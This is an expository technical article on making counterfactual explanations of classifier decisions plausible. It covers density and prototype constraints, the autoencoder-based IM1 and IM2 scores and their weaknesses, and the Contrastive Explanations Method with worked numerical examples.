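# Density and Prototype Constraints for Plausible Counterfactual Explanations

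## What makes a counterfactual explanation plausible?

A counterfactual explanation explains a single decision by a classifier by showing a changed version of the input that would have led to a different decision. The usual example is a refused loan. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) imagine a bank that rejects an applicant with an annual income of £30,000 and tells them that an income of £45,000 would have brought an offer. The applicant learns something about the decision without having to understand the model. Wachter and colleagues wrote with European data protection law in mind, and thought such explanations could help people understand a decision, contest it, and find out what to change before applying again.

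A counterfactual x' is a changed version of an original input x that the classifier should assign to a different class, the target class y'. The counterfactual is valid if the classifier assigns it to y'.

A counterfactual is plausible if it is likely among members of the target class. Some papers use "realistic" or "interpretable" for much the same thing. Valid counterfactuals are often useless because a search for only the smallest change can return an input that resembles nothing in the data. Since 2018, researchers have therefore added constraints to the search to make its results plausible. A density constraint requires the result to be likely under the data distribution. A prototype constraint pulls the result towards a point that represents the target class, such as the average of several of its members.

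### The search for the smallest change

Wachter and colleagues turned the idea into an optimisation problem. For a classifier f, they look for the x' that minimises

λ · (f(x') − y')² + d(x, x')

The squared difference is a loss, which shrinks as the prediction approaches the target. The function d measures how far x' lies from x, and the weight λ sets how much a wrong prediction costs relative to a large change. Wachter and colleagues did not fix λ in advance: they solved for x', raised λ and solved again until the prediction came close enough to the target. (Some later authors attach λ to the distance instead, so a large value then has the opposite effect.)

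A one-feature example shows the effect of the weight λ. Suppose the input is 0, the score is f(x') = x' − 1.5, with positive scores for the target class, and the target score is 0, which is the decision boundary. The minimum is at x' = 1.5λ/(1 + λ), which gives 0.75 for λ = 1, 1.35 for λ = 9, and 1.485 for λ = 99. Raising λ moves the minimum toward the boundary but never past it.

The counterfactual depends heavily on the choice of distance d. Wachter and colleagues suggest adding up the absolute changes, each divided by a measure of how much that feature varies in the data, which tends to leave most features unchanged. In one experiment, they trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grade-point average and entrance exam score, then searched for changes that would give each student an average prediction. With plain squared distance, the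 search gave the race variable, which can only be 0 or 1, values such as 0.3 and −0.4. When they forced that variable to be 0 or 1, the search changed one student's grade-point average from 3.7 to −1.6 and another's from 2.7 to 8.4. Dividing each squared change by the feature's standard deviation brought the grade-point averages back into a normal range.

This kind of rescaling treats each feature separately and does not check whether the values make sense together. Schut, Key and colleagues (2021), in *Generating Interpretable Counterfactual Explanations By Implicit Minimisation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainties*, give the example of a house with one bedroom and six bathrooms. Each number is ordinary enough on its own, but hardly any real house has both.

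### Nearly the recipe for an adversarial example

Four years before Wachter's paper, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues posed almost the same problem for a very different purpose in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They wanted the smallest perturbation r that makes an image classifier give the image x + r a chosen label l. Their approximate method was to minimise c|r| + loss(x + r, l) while keeping pixel values in the permitted range. Like Wachter's objective, this is a weighted sum of a distance and a loss towards a target class. They called the results adversarial examples, meaning inputs that a network misclassifies because of a change a person can hardly see, and found one for every sample they tried in every network they studied. On handwritten digits, a classifier was still right about half the time when random noise made the digits hardly readable, but its accuracy fell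 to zero on adversarial versions that looked almost untouched.

Wachter and colleagues knew of the overlap and called such a perturbation "a counterfactual by a different name". In *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021) later showed that, with suitable settings, Wachter's search and two standard attacks return the same point for models that are linear around the input. One of these attacks, DeepFool, takes the shortest step to the boundary of a linear approximation of the model. In the one-feature case above, that step runs from 0 to 1.5, the point that Wachter's search approaches as λ grows.

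If counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples share the same mathematics, something else has to separate them. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, argue that the difference is meaning, since an applicant understands what a higher income is but nobody can make sense of a faint change spread over hundreds of pixels. Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, objects that the two cannot be the same kind of thing, and argues from an imaginary classifier that is always right. This classifier still has counterfactuals, one of which might turn a 3 into a similar-looking 9, but it has no adversarial examples because it never misclassifies anything. On this view an adversarial example must be misclassified, whereas a counterfactual need not be. Freiesleben adds a lesser difference, that a counterfactual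 should be as close to the original as possible, while an attack works just as well from slightly further away.

Freiesleben's criterion is more useful here because it depends on what x' really is, which data can help determine. Wachter and colleagues had a looser version of this idea. They suspected that adversarial images lie slightly outside the space of real images, and concluded that coming from a "possible world" matters at least as much for a counterfactual as being close to the starting point. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026) notes that an adversarial image can be valid and close to the original but still implausible.

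Staying near the data in general does not fully solve the problem, however. Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics*, cite several studies that found adversarial examples within the data distribution. Pawelczyk and colleagues compared a counterfactual method with an adversarial attack, both of which search inside a generative model of the data. The two methods solve the same problem if they use the same generative model and the counterfactual method holds no features fixed. In the experiments, the outputs of these two methods resembled each other more than the outputs of other techniques did.

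### All the data, or the target class

Plausibility also depends on which data the counterfactual is close to. Van Looveren and Klaise (2019), in *Interpretable Counterfactual Explanations Guided by Prototypes*, give the example of a house that a model values below £500,000. The owner asks what would have to change for the model to value it above that amount. The search adds bedrooms but leaves the floor area unchanged, and the valuation rises above £500,000. The altered house is still fairly close to the housing data as a whole, since only one feature has changed. But it is unusual among houses worth more than £500,000 because its floor area is still that of a cheaper house, so Van Looveren and Klaise do not consider it a very interpretable counterfactual.

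Two densities express the distinction. The marginal density p(x) measures how thickly the data as a whole lie around a point, and the class-conditional density p(x|y') measures how thickly members of the target class do. The house with extra bedrooms has a fairly high p(x) but a low p(x|y'). Tan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Density-Guided Robust Counterfactual Explanations on Tabular Data under Model Multiplicity*, reject the marginal density as a sufficient guide because a dense region may belong to the original class. Sevellec, Fromont and colleagues (2026), in *CounterFlow*, write the stricter class-conditional requirement as a constraint, seeking the nearest valid x' for which p(x'|y') is at least some constant ε.

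Bayes' rule connects the two densities:

p(x'|y') = p(y'|x') · p(x') / p(y')

By Bayes' rule, p(x'|y') is proportional to p(y'|x') · p(x'), because the frequency of the target class, p(y'), is the same for every candidate x'. Schut and colleagues use the rule in this form. Both factors have to be high, p(x') to keep the search among real inputs and p(y'|x') to keep it among inputs that belong to the target class.

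Most neural classifiers estimate p(y'|x') with a softmax output. The network computes one score per class, and the softmax function raises e to the power of each score and divides by the sum of the results, so the outputs are positive and add up to 1. For example, scores of 3 and 1 become 0.88 and 0.12. Because the outputs add up to 1 for any input, they describe which class is likely given the input but don't indicate whether such an input ever occurs.

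Suppose there is one feature and two equally common classes. The feature is normally distributed in each class with standard deviation 1, and its mean is 0 in the original class and 4 in the target class. The best boundary is at 2, but the classifier has learned one at 1.5. The input to explain is 0, so the nearest counterfactual is 1.5, the point that the plain search found above. The table below compares it with two other points that the classifier also puts in the target class. The last column gives the true probability that a point at that value belongs to the target class.

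| x' | p(x') | p(x' \| original class) | p(x' \| target class) | True probability of target class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.074 | 0.130 | 0.018 | 12% |
| 2.34 | 0.063 | 0.026 | 0.101 | 80% |
| 5.5 | 0.065 | below 0.001 | 0.130 | above 99.9% |

The point 1.5 has the highest marginal density of the three, with seven eighths of it from the original class. A minimum of 0.07 on p(x) would therefore keep 1.5 and reject both better candidates. A minimum of 0.1 on p(x|y') rejects 1.5 and moves the nearest acceptable counterfactual to about 2.34.

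Raising the floor on the marginal density just enough to exclude 1.5 would also exclude about 14% of the target class's genuine members. If the classifier's boundary were at 1, the same approach would exclude nearly a third of them. A floor on the target-class density that is just high enough to exclude 1.5 would exclude about 1% of them.

The example also shows a weakness in the Bayes route: the classifier's mistakes carry over into the measure meant to catch them. At its own boundary, x' = 1.5, the classifier gives the target class a probability of 0.5, but the true probability is 0.12. Multiplying the classifier's output by a perfect estimate of p(x') therefore gives a target-class density of 0.074, four times the real value. Fitting a separate density to members of the target class avoids this, provided the labels come from the data and not from the classifier. Whether a counterfactual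 should correct for the classifier's mistakes is a separate question, since an explanation should also be faithful, meaning consistent with what the classifier has learned.

Definitions in the literature are looser. *Uncertainty Quantification as a Principled Foundation for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) requires a plausible counterfactual to come from the data manifold, the region of the input space where real data lie, but does not mention class. In *Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning*, Verma, Dickerson and Hines (2020) ask that a counterfactual be close to the training data and respect the correlations among features. The house with extra bedrooms might well meet either definition.

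### Plausible, valid, sparse, actionable, unambiguous

Plausibility is one of several properties that researchers want from a counterfactual. In *CEL*, a benchmark of 14 counterfactual methods, Furman, Lenkiewicz and colleagues (2026) note that methods that aim only for validity and closeness often produce unrealistic explanations, and that current methods have to trade several criteria off against each other.

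Validity depends on the classifier and plausibility depends on the data, so a point can have one without the other. In the example above, 1.5 is valid but implausible. If the classifier's boundary were at 3, the point 2.9 would be invalid but quite plausible, with a target-class density of 0.22.

A sparse counterfactual changes few features. Adding bedrooms to a house and changing nothing else is as sparse as possible, but the result would be more plausible only if the floor area grew too. Van Looveren and Klaise found that this trade-off between sparsity and plausibility is common. Making a counterfactual more plausible can also move it further from the original. Verma and colleagues illustrate this with two paths across a decision boundary, a short one that leaves the region of the training data and a longer one that follows it. A penalty for leaving the data steers the search towards the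 longer path. Tan and colleagues warn that setting the minimum density too high can make the change very large or leave no reachable counterfactual.

A counterfactual is actionable if the person can make the changes it requires. Schut and colleagues consider a landlord in Boston whose house is unlikely to sell for $300,000. A counterfactual that places the identical house in New York is realistic but useless, because the landlord cannot move the house there. Verma and colleagues make a similar point about Alice, a loan applicant who cannot act on advice to become ten years younger. Many approved borrowers may be just like Alice but ten years younger, so density alone will not rule out this advice. The practical remedy is to lock certain features before the search begins.

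An unambiguous counterfactual clearly belongs to one class. Schut and colleagues give an ambiguous example, a handwritten 9 altered towards a 4 until it could be read as either. A floor on p(x|y') does not rule out ambiguity, because a point can be reasonably likely among members of one class and equally likely among members of another. In the two-class example, a floor of 0.05 puts the nearest counterfactual at 1.96, where the target class has a true probability of 46%.

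### What the classifier leaves out

An ordinary classifier does not estimate p(x'), and its confidence is a poor substitute. In the two-class example, even a flawless classifier would give the target class a probability above 0.999999 at x' = 10, because the original class is farther away than the target class. But the target-class density there is only about 0.000000006. A search that maximizes the softmax output can therefore end up far from any real input.

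Some methods draw the missing information from the classifier's own uncertainty. Most earlier methods instead train an auxiliary model, a second model that represents the data. The most common choice is an autoencoder, a neural network with an encoder that compresses an input into a short list of numbers and a decoder that rebuilds the input from that list. The two are trained together so that the rebuilt inputs closely match the originals. Because the list is too short to hold everything, the network has to rely on regularities in its training data, such as the way strokes join in handwritten digits. It tends to reconstruct inputs without those regularities poorly, so a large reconstruction error suggests, but does not prove, that an input is unfamiliar.

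The short lists form a latent space, in which each input is a point and similar inputs tend to lie near one another. Distances there can be more meaningful than distances between raw inputs. Shifting a handwritten 7 two pixels to the left changes a large share of its pixel values, but a good encoder may move its latent point only slightly. Averaging also makes sense in a latent space. The pixel-by-pixel average of twenty 7s is a grey smudge, while the average of their encodings can represent a typical 7 fairly well.

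## How is plausibility measured?

For real data, nobody knows the true density of the target class, so researchers score counterfactuals with proxies based on autoencoder reconstruction errors, distances to real examples, or a model's density estimates.

### Two scores built from autoencoders

Van Looveren and Klaise proposed two scores, IM1 and IM2, that several later papers adopted. Both depend on training some autoencoders on a single class, since such a network tends to rebuild members of its own class better than other inputs. Let AE_o be an autoencoder trained only on the original class, AE_t one trained only on the target class, and AE one trained on all classes. The scores are

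IM1 = ‖x' − AE_t(x')‖² / (‖x' − AE_o(x')‖² + ε)

IM2 = ‖AE_t(x') − AE(x')‖² / (‖x'‖₁ + ε)

where ‖·‖² is a sum of squared differences, ‖x'‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values in x', and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Lower is better for both.

IM1 divides the target-class autoencoder's error in reconstructing x' by the original-class autoencoder's error. IM2 measures the difference between the target-class autoencoder's reconstruction of x' and that of an autoencoder trained on all classes. Van Looveren and Klaise reason that if the two reconstructions are nearly the same, the target class describes x' as well as the whole dataset does. They divide by ‖x'‖₁ to try to make scores comparable across classes.

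They illustrate the scores with a 5 from MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits. A search that penalised reconstruction error but had no prototype produced a counterfactual that the classifier labelled 3. It still looked like a 5, and the all-class autoencoder reconstructed it as a clear 5. The counterfactual scored 1.81 on IM1 and 0.15 on IM2. Adding a prototype to the search produced a recognisable 6, with an IM1 of 1.04 and an IM2 of 0.12.

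An IM1 above 1 means that the original-class autoencoder rebuilds the image better than the target-class one. Both images score above 1, including the 6 that Van Looveren and Klaise present as a success. But 1 is not a strict threshold, because the two autoencoders are separate networks, and one may be more accurate. If the autoencoder for 5s rebuilt real 6s with an average error of 10, and the autoencoder for 6s rebuilt them with an average error of 10.4, a typical real 6 would also score about 1.04. It is therefore better to compare a counterfactual's score with the scores of real members of the target class under the same autoencoders. The two images also have different target classes, so some of the gap between 1.81 and 1.04 may only reflect a difference in how hard 3s and 6s are to rebuild.

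IM1 is a ratio, so it also doesn't show how large the errors are. Errors of 40 and 50 give an IM1 of 0.8, as do errors of 4 and 5, although the image with the larger errors may resemble neither class. IM2 never compares x' with either reconstruction, so it is low whenever both autoencoders turn a strange input into the same ordinary digit.

### A check with images that should fail

Schut and colleagues tested whether the scores can separate real digits from unrelated images. They trained the autoencoders on MNIST and scored two sets of images as if they were counterfactuals. The first contained real MNIST digits from the target class, which are as plausible as a counterfactual can be. The second contained random images from EMNIST, a larger collection of handwritten characters in the same format. The IM1 scores of the two sets differed significantly at the 5% level. The IM2 scores did not,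 so Schut and colleagues left IM2 out of their evaluation.

This test was easy because the real digits came from MNIST's training images, which the autoencoders had probably learned from. IM2's failure is therefore more serious. IM1's success is also limited evidence, because a difference in average score between real digits and unrelated characters does not show that IM1 can rank two counterfactuals that differ by a few strokes.

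It is unclear which version of IM1 Schut and colleagues computed. Their formula has the original-class autoencoder in the denominator, as above, but their text describes it as one trained on all classes, and their appendix lists an all-class autoencoder in the set-up for IM1. An all-class autoencoder has also learned from the target class, so a perfect counterfactual would score around 1 with it in the denominator, whereas it should usually score lower with the original-class autoencoder. Their IM1 values may therefore not be on the same scale as those of Van Looveren and Klaise.

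### Distances, outliers and likelihoods

Other scores do without class-specific autoencoders. Altmeyer, Farmanbar and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals*, define an implausibility score as the average distance from x' to a sample X of real members of the target class:

implausibility(x') = (1/|X|) · Σ dist(x', x), summed over all x in X

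This score is adapted from one that uses only the nearest member of the target class. Averaging over several members protects against the nearest one being an outlier.

When a class has more than one cluster, averaging distances can make a point between clusters seem more plausible than a point at the centre of one. Suppose that half the target class is normally distributed around 4 and half around 10, both with standard deviation 1. The point 7 lies between the clusters, where the density is 0.004. The density at 4, the centre of a cluster, is 0.2, about 45 times as high. But the average distance to the class is 3.0 from 7 and 3.4 from 4, so the implausibility score rates 7 as more plausible than 4.

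A nearest-neighbour score would usually catch this, since a point in the gap has no close neighbours, but it fails if a single stray example lies there. *COUNTARFACTUALS* (Dandl, Blesch and colleagues, 2024) points out this weakness in an earlier method of Dandl's, which by default measured the distance to just one neighbour and so can settle in a sparse region near a single real example.

Dandl and colleagues also compared scores with the true likelihood, which they could calculate for any point in their synthetic datasets of 2 to 20 features. They produced counterfactuals with several methods and checked how closely each score's ranking of them matched the ranking by true likelihood. The median rank correlation was 0.69 for nearest-neighbour distance and 0.84 for a density estimate from an adversarial random forest, a set of decision trees trained to tell real data from synthetic data.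 The density estimate was their own proposal, but the true likelihood does not depend on either score. Both scores compare a point with the data as a whole, regardless of class, so the result is weak evidence of how well either would track the density of the target class.

Outlier detectors can also measure plausibility. One of them, the local outlier factor, compares the density of the data around a point with the density around its neighbours. *CONFEX* (2025), which proposes a method for generating counterfactuals, uses it to score each one +1 if it is consistent with the data and −1 if it is implausible. This score doesn't show how plausible or implausible a counterfactual is. Because the comparison is local, a point in a sparse region can also score +1 if its neighbours are equally isolated.

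*Fair Recourse for All* (2026) uses the reconstruction error of one denoising autoencoder, a network trained to restore clean inputs from corrupted ones. Because one autoencoder covers the whole dataset, its error cannot show whether x' resembles the right class. The false 3 described above could score well on such a measure, because the search that produced it kept this kind of error low.

Likelihood under a density model is closest to the definition of plausibility. In their benchmark, Furman and colleagues score each counterfactual by its log-likelihood under a masked autoregressive flow. This is a type of normalizing flow, which turns a simple distribution such as a bell curve into the data distribution through reversible steps, so the model's density at any point can be calculated exactly. The model may still fit the data badly. A flow fitted to all the data also measures p(x) rather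 than p(x|y'), so the house with extra bedrooms could still score well. Log-likelihoods depend on units too. Recording income in thousands of pounds instead of pounds raises every log-likelihood by 6.9, the natural logarithm of 1,000, without changing any applicant.

Distance scores have the same problem with units, and they also depend on the choice of distance. *Uncertainty Quantification as a Principled Foundation for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* notes that plausibility scores usually use generic distances such as Euclidean distance, and suggests that future scores should rely more on uncertainty estimates. Altmeyer and colleagues use Euclidean distance for tables but structural dissimilarity for images, which compares local patterns instead of single pixels. They acknowledge that someone has to choose a suitable distance for each kind of data.

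### Tests on digits and faces

Hvilshøj, Iosifidis and Assent (2021), in *On Quantitative Evaluations of Counterfactuals*, tested several of these scores on images. They generated counterfactuals with Wachter's search, Van Looveren and Klaise's prototype search, and a generative method of their own. They judged the generative method's images the most realistic, but did not ask other people to rate them. The other two methods often made faint changes that resembled adversarial examples. The generative method also explained a different classifier from the other two, so they drew conclusions only about the scores.

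Their first finding is that the scores depend on how the pixels are scaled. They scored the same MNIST counterfactuals with pixel values from −0.5 to 0.5 and then from 0 to 1, training new autoencoders for each range. The average IM1 for Wachter's search was 0.99 with the first range and 1.06 with the second, which is another reason not to treat 1 as a threshold. IM2 rose by a factor of 3.7 to 8.6, depending on the method.

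The denominator of IM2 probably explains a good part of this. In a black-and-white image of 784 pixels, of which 100 are white, the absolute pixel values add up to 100 if black is 0 and white is 1, but to 392 if black is −0.5 and white is 0.5. The same difference between reconstructions would give an IM2 almost four times as high on the 0-to-1 scale.

The generative method had the best IM1 and IM2 under each scaling, and it still did when Hvilshøj and colleagues repeated the scoring with ten sets of newly trained models. Comparing scores across papers can be misleading, however, because the prototype search on one scale would have beaten the generative method on the other, reversing the true order. Published IM2 values from two papers that used different scales differ by about a factor of ten, and Hvilshøj and colleagues think scaling is part of the reason.

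Both scores also had problems on individual images. An almost completely black image had a better IM2 than a recognisable 8, presumably because an image with little in it is easy to reconstruct. A 1 changed towards a 7 and a 1 changed towards a 0 looked about equally realistic, but the first had an IM1 twice as good. Hvilshøj and colleagues conclude that IM1 is more useful as an average over many images than as a score for a single image. They also repeat advice from Mahajan, Tan and Sharma to report the numerator and denominator of each score separately.

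Neither score was much use on a harder dataset, CelebA-HQ, which contains photographs of faces. The task was to add or remove make-up. The table shows the averages of both scores, along with two other kinds of score. The Fréchet distance compares the mean and covariance of the counterfactuals' features inside a neural network with those of the original images, and lower is better. The oracle score is the share of counterfactuals for which a second, separately trained classifier agrees with the first.

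| Method | IM1 | IM2 × 100 | Fréchet distance | Oracle score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter's search | 0.98 | 0.47 | 206 | 83% |
| Prototype search | 0.99 | 0.52 | 484 | 33% |
| Generative method | 1.03 | 0.53 | 98 | 90% |

IM1 and IM2 scores barely differ between the methods, and both metrics rank the most realistic images last, whereas the Fréchet distance and the oracle score rank them first.

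The Fréchet distance describes a whole set of images, so a method could score well by returning realistic faces unrelated to the originals. It was also misleading on MNIST, where Wachter's search scored 50 and the generative method 91 (lower is better). The oracle score is based on the assumption that tiny adversarial changes seldom work on a second classifier, and it will be too high when they do. Hvilshøj and colleagues recommend reporting a realism score such as the Fréchet distance together with a score based on other classifiers.

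The label variation score is designed for data with several labels per image. It uses a separate classifier for each label and measures how much each classifier's prediction shifts between the original and the counterfactual. Adding make-up to a face, for example, should shift the prediction for "wearing lipstick" but hardly affect the one for "smiling". The score was tested on artificial images in which a few coloured pixels in the corner determined the class and the digit was irrelevant. The score for the digit was zero for the generative method, which left the digit unchanged, and high for the other two methods, which altered it.

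A good result on any of these scores may not reflect how people judge the explanation. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (Liedeker, Ell and colleagues, 2026) found almost no correlation between people's ratings and either nearest-neighbour distance or a version of the oracle score.

### Do autoencoder scores favour autoencoder methods?

Some methods search for counterfactuals with a low reconstruction error, so using reconstruction error to measure plausibility could give them an unfair advantage. This is most obvious when the same autoencoder is used for both the search and the evaluation. The optimiser can find implausible inputs that this autoencoder happens to reconstruct well, and those inputs would then score well.

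*NICE* (Brughmans, Leyman and Martens, 2021) starts from a real example of another class and copies its feature values into the original input one at a time until the decision changes. One version chooses each value partly by how much it lowers an autoencoder's reconstruction error. Brughmans and colleagues describe this criterion as very similar to the metrics IM1 and IM2.

Van Looveren and Klaise trained separate class-specific autoencoders for scoring, with a different architecture from the one that guided their search. It is less clear whether they also trained a separate all-class autoencoder for IM2, because their paper uses the same symbol for it as for the one in the search penalty. Using the same autoencoder for both would not automatically lower IM2. The penalty pushes AE(x') towards x', and if the two become equal, the numerator of IM2 becomes the target-class reconstruction error,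 which is also the numerator of IM1.

The results do not show a large advantage for searches that use an autoencoder either. Adding the autoencoder penalty to the plain search improved IM1 from 1.56 to 1.36 and IM2 only from 0.165 to 0.160. Adding it to a search that already had a prototype made both scores slightly worse, although Van Looveren and Klaise also halved the prototype's weight. In the MNIST test by Hvilshøj and colleagues, who trained separate autoencoders for searching and scoring, the prototype search had almost the same IM1 as Wachter's search, which uses no autoencoder. Schut and colleagues' method, which also has no autoencoder, obtained better IM1 scores than the prototype search.

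Even with separate networks, a subtler bias could remain, because two autoencoders with the same design and training data are likely to make similar mistakes, such as reconstructing nearly blank images too well. Counterfactuals that exploit one autoencoder's mistakes may therefore also score well on the other. A direct test would score the same counterfactuals with the search's own autoencoder, an independent one, and a different kind of measure. The known likelihood of synthetic data, used in the experiment by Dandl and colleagues, is one such measure, but it is available only for data much simpler than photographs.

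## How does an autoencoder penalty keep a counterfactual close to the data?

An autoencoder can guide the search for a counterfactual as well as score the result. *Explanations based on the Missing* (Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues, 2018) was an early paper to do this. Its Contrastive Explanations Method (CEM) adds an autoencoder's reconstruction error to the loss that the search minimises, which penalises candidates that the autoencoder reconstructs poorly.

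### What is present and what is missing

CEM borrows the terms "pertinent positive" and "pertinent negative" from medicine and criminology. A patient with a cough, a cold and a fever, but no sputum or chills, probably has flu and not pneumonia. The symptoms present are pertinent positives, and the absent ones are pertinent negatives.

For a classifier, a pertinent positive is a minimal part of the input that is enough to produce the same class. A pertinent negative is a minimal addition that would change the class, so it must be absent for the class to stay the same. If the input is a handwritten 3, the pertinent positive might be a few of its strokes on a black background, which the classifier still labels 3. The pertinent negative might be a short horizontal line at the top that would turn the 3 into a 5.

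Adding a pertinent negative to an input produces a counterfactual. *Efficient computation of contrastive explanations* (2020) uses this to reduce finding a pertinent negative to finding a counterfactual. A pertinent positive is not a counterfactual because the class stays the same.

CEM's user does not choose the target class, since the search accepts any class except the original one. In one experiment below, the classifier rated an invoice medium risk, and CEM moved it to high risk rather than low risk because that took a smaller change.

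### The objective

Let x be the input, δ the change, and x' = x + δ the candidate. To find a pertinent negative, CEM minimises

c · L(x') + β · Σ|δᵢ| + Σδᵢ² + γ · ‖x' − AE(x')‖²

The first term rewards a change of class. L is a hinge loss, which falls steadily and then stops at a fixed floor:

L(x') = max( s_o(x') − s_other(x'), −κ )

Here s_o is the classifier's score for the original class and s_other is its highest score for any other class. In the notebook *CEM MNIST*, from IBM's explanation toolkit AIX360, a classifier gives one digit a score of 19.4 for class 3 and 14.4 for class 5. The loss for the unchanged digit is therefore about 5. It reaches 0 when the two classes tie and becomes negative when class 5 scores higher.

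The confidence margin κ sets how far this loss term can fall. With κ = 0, it stops falling when the original and new classes tie, so it doesn't push the candidate past the decision boundary. With κ = 2, it keeps falling until the new class leads by 2, which is a softmax probability of about 88% if the other classes are negligible. If the term uses probabilities instead of raw scores, the lead can never exceed 1, so raising κ above 1 has no effect.

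The next two terms form the elastic-net cost, which is the sum of squared changes plus β times the sum of absolute changes. With β = 0.1, the absolute part is larger for any pixel that changes by less than 0.1, and it tends to remove such small changes altogether. The squared part is larger above 0.1 and discourages very large changes. *EAD* (2017), which uses the same cost for adversarial attacks, notes that the combination can select groups of highly correlated features, which the absolute part alone does poorly.

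The last term is the autoencoder penalty, γ times the squared difference between the candidate and its reconstruction AE(x'). Dhurandhar and colleagues set γ to 100 when they used it. At that setting, an increase of only 0.03 in the squared reconstruction error adds 3 to the loss, as much as the elastic-net term adds when ten pixels are brightened by 0.5 each. The search will therefore make a noticeably larger change if the autoencoder reconstructs the result better.

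The objective for pertinent positives has the same form, but δ is the part of the input that remains. The hinge loss rewards keeping the original class, and the penalty applies to the reconstruction of δ itself.

### Only additions

A pertinent negative may only add to the input. In MNIST a black pixel counts as no signal, so the search can brighten pixels but not darken them. Dhurandhar and colleagues contrast this with adversarial attacks, which add and remove at the same time. The restriction also rules out some natural counterfactuals, such as turning an 8 into a 3 by erasing part of its left side.

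The meaning of an addition is less clear for other kinds of data. In the published NeurIPS reviews of *Explanations based on the Missing* (2018), one reviewer asked how the paper's set notation for "missing parts" applies to continuous variables.

### The solver

CEM uses a projected version of FISTA, the fast iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm that Beck and Teboulle (2009) introduced in *A Fast Iterative Shrinkage-Thresholding Algorithm for Linear Inverse Problems*. Ordinary gradient descent handles the absolute-value term badly, because its slope jumps at zero. FISTA deals with that term separately. Starting from no change, each iteration has four steps:

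1. Take a gradient step on all the terms except the absolute one. If a pixel's change is 0.30, its gradient is −4 and the step size is 0.01, the new value is 0.34.
2. Shrink every value towards zero by β, and set anything within β of zero to exactly zero. With β = 0.1, 0.34 becomes 0.24 and 0.07 becomes 0.
3. Project the result onto the allowed range, which turns any negative change into 0 and cuts any change that is too large back to the maximum.
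4. Add momentum by moving a little further in the direction of the latest change, and project again. The next gradient step starts from this point.

CEM's published update shrinks by the whole of β, whereas Beck and Teboulle's shrinks by β multiplied by the step size, which would be 0.001 here. An implementation that followed CEM's formula exactly would behave as if the weight on absolute changes were β divided by the step size, or 10 instead of 0.1 at the start. It would change fewer pixels than the stated objective implies.

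Beck and Teboulle proved that the gap between FISTA's objective value and the minimum shrinks in proportion to 1/k² after k iterations, compared with 1/k for the simpler method it improves. The proof requires a convex objective, which has no local minima above the global minimum where a search can get stuck. Objectives that involve neural networks are generally not convex, so CEM is not guaranteed to find the smallest change.

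The last iterate is not necessarily the answer. CEM looks back over all the iterates, keeps those that changed the class, and returns the one with the lowest elastic-net cost. (The paper states the condition as a hinge loss of exactly 0, which fits κ = 0. With a larger margin the loss goes on to −κ.)

This rule leaves out the reconstruction error. Suppose one valid iterate has an elastic-net penalty of 3.0 and a squared reconstruction error of 0.20, and another has 3.1 and 0.05. With γ = 100, these two terms of the objective sum to 23.0 for the first and 8.1 for the second, but the rule picks the first. The autoencoder therefore influences which candidates the search visits but not the final choice among them.

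### What the user has to supply

The user chooses four main settings. The table shows the values from the paper and the defaults in Alibi, an open-source library from the company Seldon.

| Setting | What it controls | Value in the 2018 paper | Default in Alibi |
|---|---|---|---|
| c | Weight on changing the class | Starts at 0.1, nine searches | Starts at 10, ten searches |
| β | Weight on absolute changes | 0.1 | 0.1 |
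| γ | Weight on reconstruction error | 0 or 100 | 0 |
| κ | Margin by which the new class must lead | Any value from 0 up | 0 |

CEM adjusts c automatically. If a search never changes the class, the next search uses a c ten times as large. Otherwise, the next search uses an averaged value. In the paper, each explanation took nine searches of 1,000 iterations. Each of these 9,000 steps needed gradients from the classifier and, when γ was above 0, from the autoencoder.

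There is no similar procedure for β, γ or κ. A NeurIPS reviewer complained that the main paper did not discuss how to choose c, β and γ, and that the supplement gave only procedural information. Alibi's default γ turns the penalty off, so a user who accepts the defaults gets no plausibility constraint. Seldon's MNIST example sets γ to 100 and has the user specify which pixel value counts as no information.

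The autoencoder is the only extra model. For MNIST, Dhurandhar and colleagues used a convolutional network that compresses a 28 by 28 pixel image into a 14 by 14 map of numbers. This compression, from 784 numbers to 196, is mild enough that the network can probably rebuild some shapes that are not digits.

### Three experiments

Dhurandhar and colleagues tested CEM on handwritten digits, invoices and brain scans. On all three datasets, every pertinent negative changed the class and every pertinent positive preserved it. The search therefore always found a valid answer, but this is weak evidence of the explanations' quality, since CEM only returns candidates that pass this test.

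Dhurandhar and colleagues used an autoencoder only in their MNIST experiment, where they ran CEM with and without it on a selection of digit images. The classifier was a convolutional network with a test accuracy of 99.4%. With the autoencoder, the line that turned a 4 into a 9 was more pronounced, and the loop that turned a 1 into a 6 was much thicker. When a 0 became an 8, the extra pixels made the two loops more similar in size. The pertinent positives contained all the pixels highlighted without the autoencoder, plus some more.

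Dhurandhar and colleagues concluded from looking at the images that the autoencoder clearly improved the explanations in many cases. One reviewer called these statements "quite subjective" and wanted a quantitative evaluation with several people. According to a second reviewer, they replied that no quantitative test of visual explanations was widely accepted, and that reviewer answered that several usable tests existed. The images show that the penalty made the changes larger, as expected from the objective, but they are weak evidence that it made the changes more plausible. Van Looveren and Klaise later measured only a modest gain from the penalty.

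The second dataset held one year of invoices, numbering in the millions, from tens of thousands of vendors. A team had labelled each invoice as low, medium or high risk, and a neural network learned to predict the label with 91.6% accuracy. Its inputs included events such as a vendor appearing on a list of forbidden parties or having only a PO box. Experts then judged whether the explanations for 45 invoices, 15 from each class, were suitable.

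They accepted 90.3% of CEM's pertinent positives and 94.7% of its pertinent negatives. They also judged the features that two established methods marked as supporting the decision, accepting 86.6% for LIME, which fits a simple model around a single input, and 88.2% for LRP, which traces a network's output back to its inputs. Neither method produces anything like a pertinent negative, so there is no baseline for the 94.7%.

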